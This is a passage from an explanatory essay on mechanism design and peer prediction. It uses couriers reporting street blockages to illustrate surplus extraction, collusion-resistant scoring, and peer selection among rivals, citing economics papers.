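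Bets may not separate the agents even if the designer knows the distribution perfectly, because a bet distinguishes agents only by what they expect others to report. If a courier with a cost of 5 and one with a cost of 20 expected the same reports from their rivals, they would expect to pay the same fee. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that economists concluded that full extraction is almost always possible because of how they had modeled the set of possible distributions. If that set includes cases like the couriers' and every mixture of the distributions in it, full extraction is almost never possible.

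Kosenok and Severinov reply that private information often does shape expectations about others. A mining company, for example, learns from its survey both what a site is worth and what its competitors have probably found. The same is true of a blocked street but usually not of idle time, because a courier that has been parked for 20 minutes learns little from this about what other couriers will report.

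### Lying together

The two couriers could agree to say "blocked" every time. Their reports would always match, so each would win 1 on every trip in addition to the detour pay.

A and B would not need to agree to lie. If A expects B to say "blocked" whatever B sees, A does best to say it too. Both saying "blocked" is therefore an equilibrium, and it earns them more than honest reporting, which only breaks even.

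Suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose A sees a clear street and thinks there is a 40% chance that B always says "blocked". A then expects B to say "clear" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so A is more likely to match B by lying. *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) studies this problem with two investigators who report whether a defendant is guilty. Rewarding matching reports can fail even if bias is very rare, because an unbiased investigator may still suspect the other of it. The paper proposes different payments to solve the problem.

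Another answer is to compare reports on many tasks. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes and co-authors, 2016) builds on a mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which rewards two agents when their reports on the same task match and penalizes them when their reports on different tasks match. If half of all streets are blocked, the average scores are as follows.

| What both couriers do | Agree on the same street | Agree on different streets | Score |
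|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Always say "blocked" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always say the opposite of what they saw | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |

Parkes and co-authors extend this to reports with more than two possible answers. In their mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and agents that report without looking earn strictly less. In one version, the designer learns the correlations from the reports, and honest reporting is then only approximately the best-paid equilibrium.

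The score still has to outweigh what an agent gains elsewhere by lying. If a false "blocked" report is worth 6 to the agent, always reporting "blocked" gains it 3 per street on average, so the platform has to multiply the score by 10.

The couriers can also get around the comparison by conspiring. They could agree to report "blocked" for every street whose name starts with a letter from A to M. If that covers half the streets, their reports would always agree about the same street and agree about different streets half the time, for a score of 0.5. The platform can make such deals harder by picking the second courier at random and keeping its identity secret.

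### Rivals as witnesses

The best-informed witness is often a competitor. Courier B, waiting at the same station as A, knows whether A is there but may want A's job. If getting A rejected is worth 6 to B, the platform can use a separate bet to deter B from lying, provided someone else can contradict B.

Without payments, comparing the reports of two rivals may achieve nothing. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, study two agents who both want the same prize, which one of them must get. They show that correlation then makes the designer's problem harder:

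1. Either agent could ignore what it knows and choose its report at random, using each report as often as honest agents do. Honesty must give it at least as good a chance of winning.
2. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither can do strictly better by being honest than by reporting at random. Every report must therefore give an agent the same chance, whatever it knows.
3. Suppose that by saying "blocked" instead of "clear", A changes its chance of winning by *x* if B says "blocked" and by *y* if B says "clear". With 80% agreement, step 2 requires 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0. Both equations hold only if *x* and *y* are zero.

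Therefore, neither A's report nor B's can affect who wins. If payments are impossible and the stricter, full-rank version of the Crémer–McLean condition holds, the designer can do no better than choose a winner without asking for reports. With payments, the same condition would let the designer extract the full surplus.

Independent information can be more useful. Suppose A and B each know one of two unrelated facts, each equally likely to be true or false. A is the better choice exactly when both facts are true or both are false. The platform can give the job to A when the reports match and to B when they differ. Each agent then has an even chance of getting the job whatever it reports, so neither has a reason to lie.

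With more candidates, the designer can ask some candidates about the others. Niemeyer and Preusser (2024), in *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, require that no agent can improve its chance of winning by misrepresenting its rivals. They find that the best mechanisms improve on ordinary review panels by asking the candidates and by using lotteries. In a simple version, the platform picks one of three couriers at random to judge which of the other two is better. The judge cannot win and so has no reason to lie, but a third of the time the judge is the best courier, who then cannot get the job.

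Witnesses may also care which of their rivals wins. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) assumes that candidates all know who is qualified, but prefer friends to strangers and strangers to enemies. If the planner knows these relationships, it can ignore what candidates report about themselves, their friends and their enemies. A candidate can then win only if everyone neutral toward it calls it qualified. This always selects a qualified candidate when there is one, provided that every two candidates have a colleague who is neutral toward both.

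For example, suppose A and B are qualified, C is not, and all three are neutral toward each other. A and B each get the job half the time. If B falsely calls A unqualified, A's chance falls to zero and the job goes unfilled half the time. B's chance stays at one half, so B neither gains nor loses by lying. If the planner does not know who is friends with whom, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy and always select a qualified candidate.

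Agents have more reason to report truthfully about their rivals if they share in the winner's success. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies agents who each know how suitable some of the others are and benefit from a suitable winner. Suppose courier A's suitability is 1, courier B's is 0.8, and every courier receives half the value of a colleague's work. B would earn 0.8 from doing the job and 0.5 from A doing it, so B has an incentive to claim that it is more suitable than A. But if the platform cancels the job half the time when A and B disagree, B can expect at most 0.4 from contesting it, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by conceding.

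Makihara proves that a mechanism can always select the best agent, whatever the agents believe about each other, if and only if at least two of them know everyone's suitability. One such agent is enough if agents never completely rule out that their own report will matter. These results depend on the shared benefit. A courier paid only for its own deliveries gains nothing when a better-placed rival gets the job.
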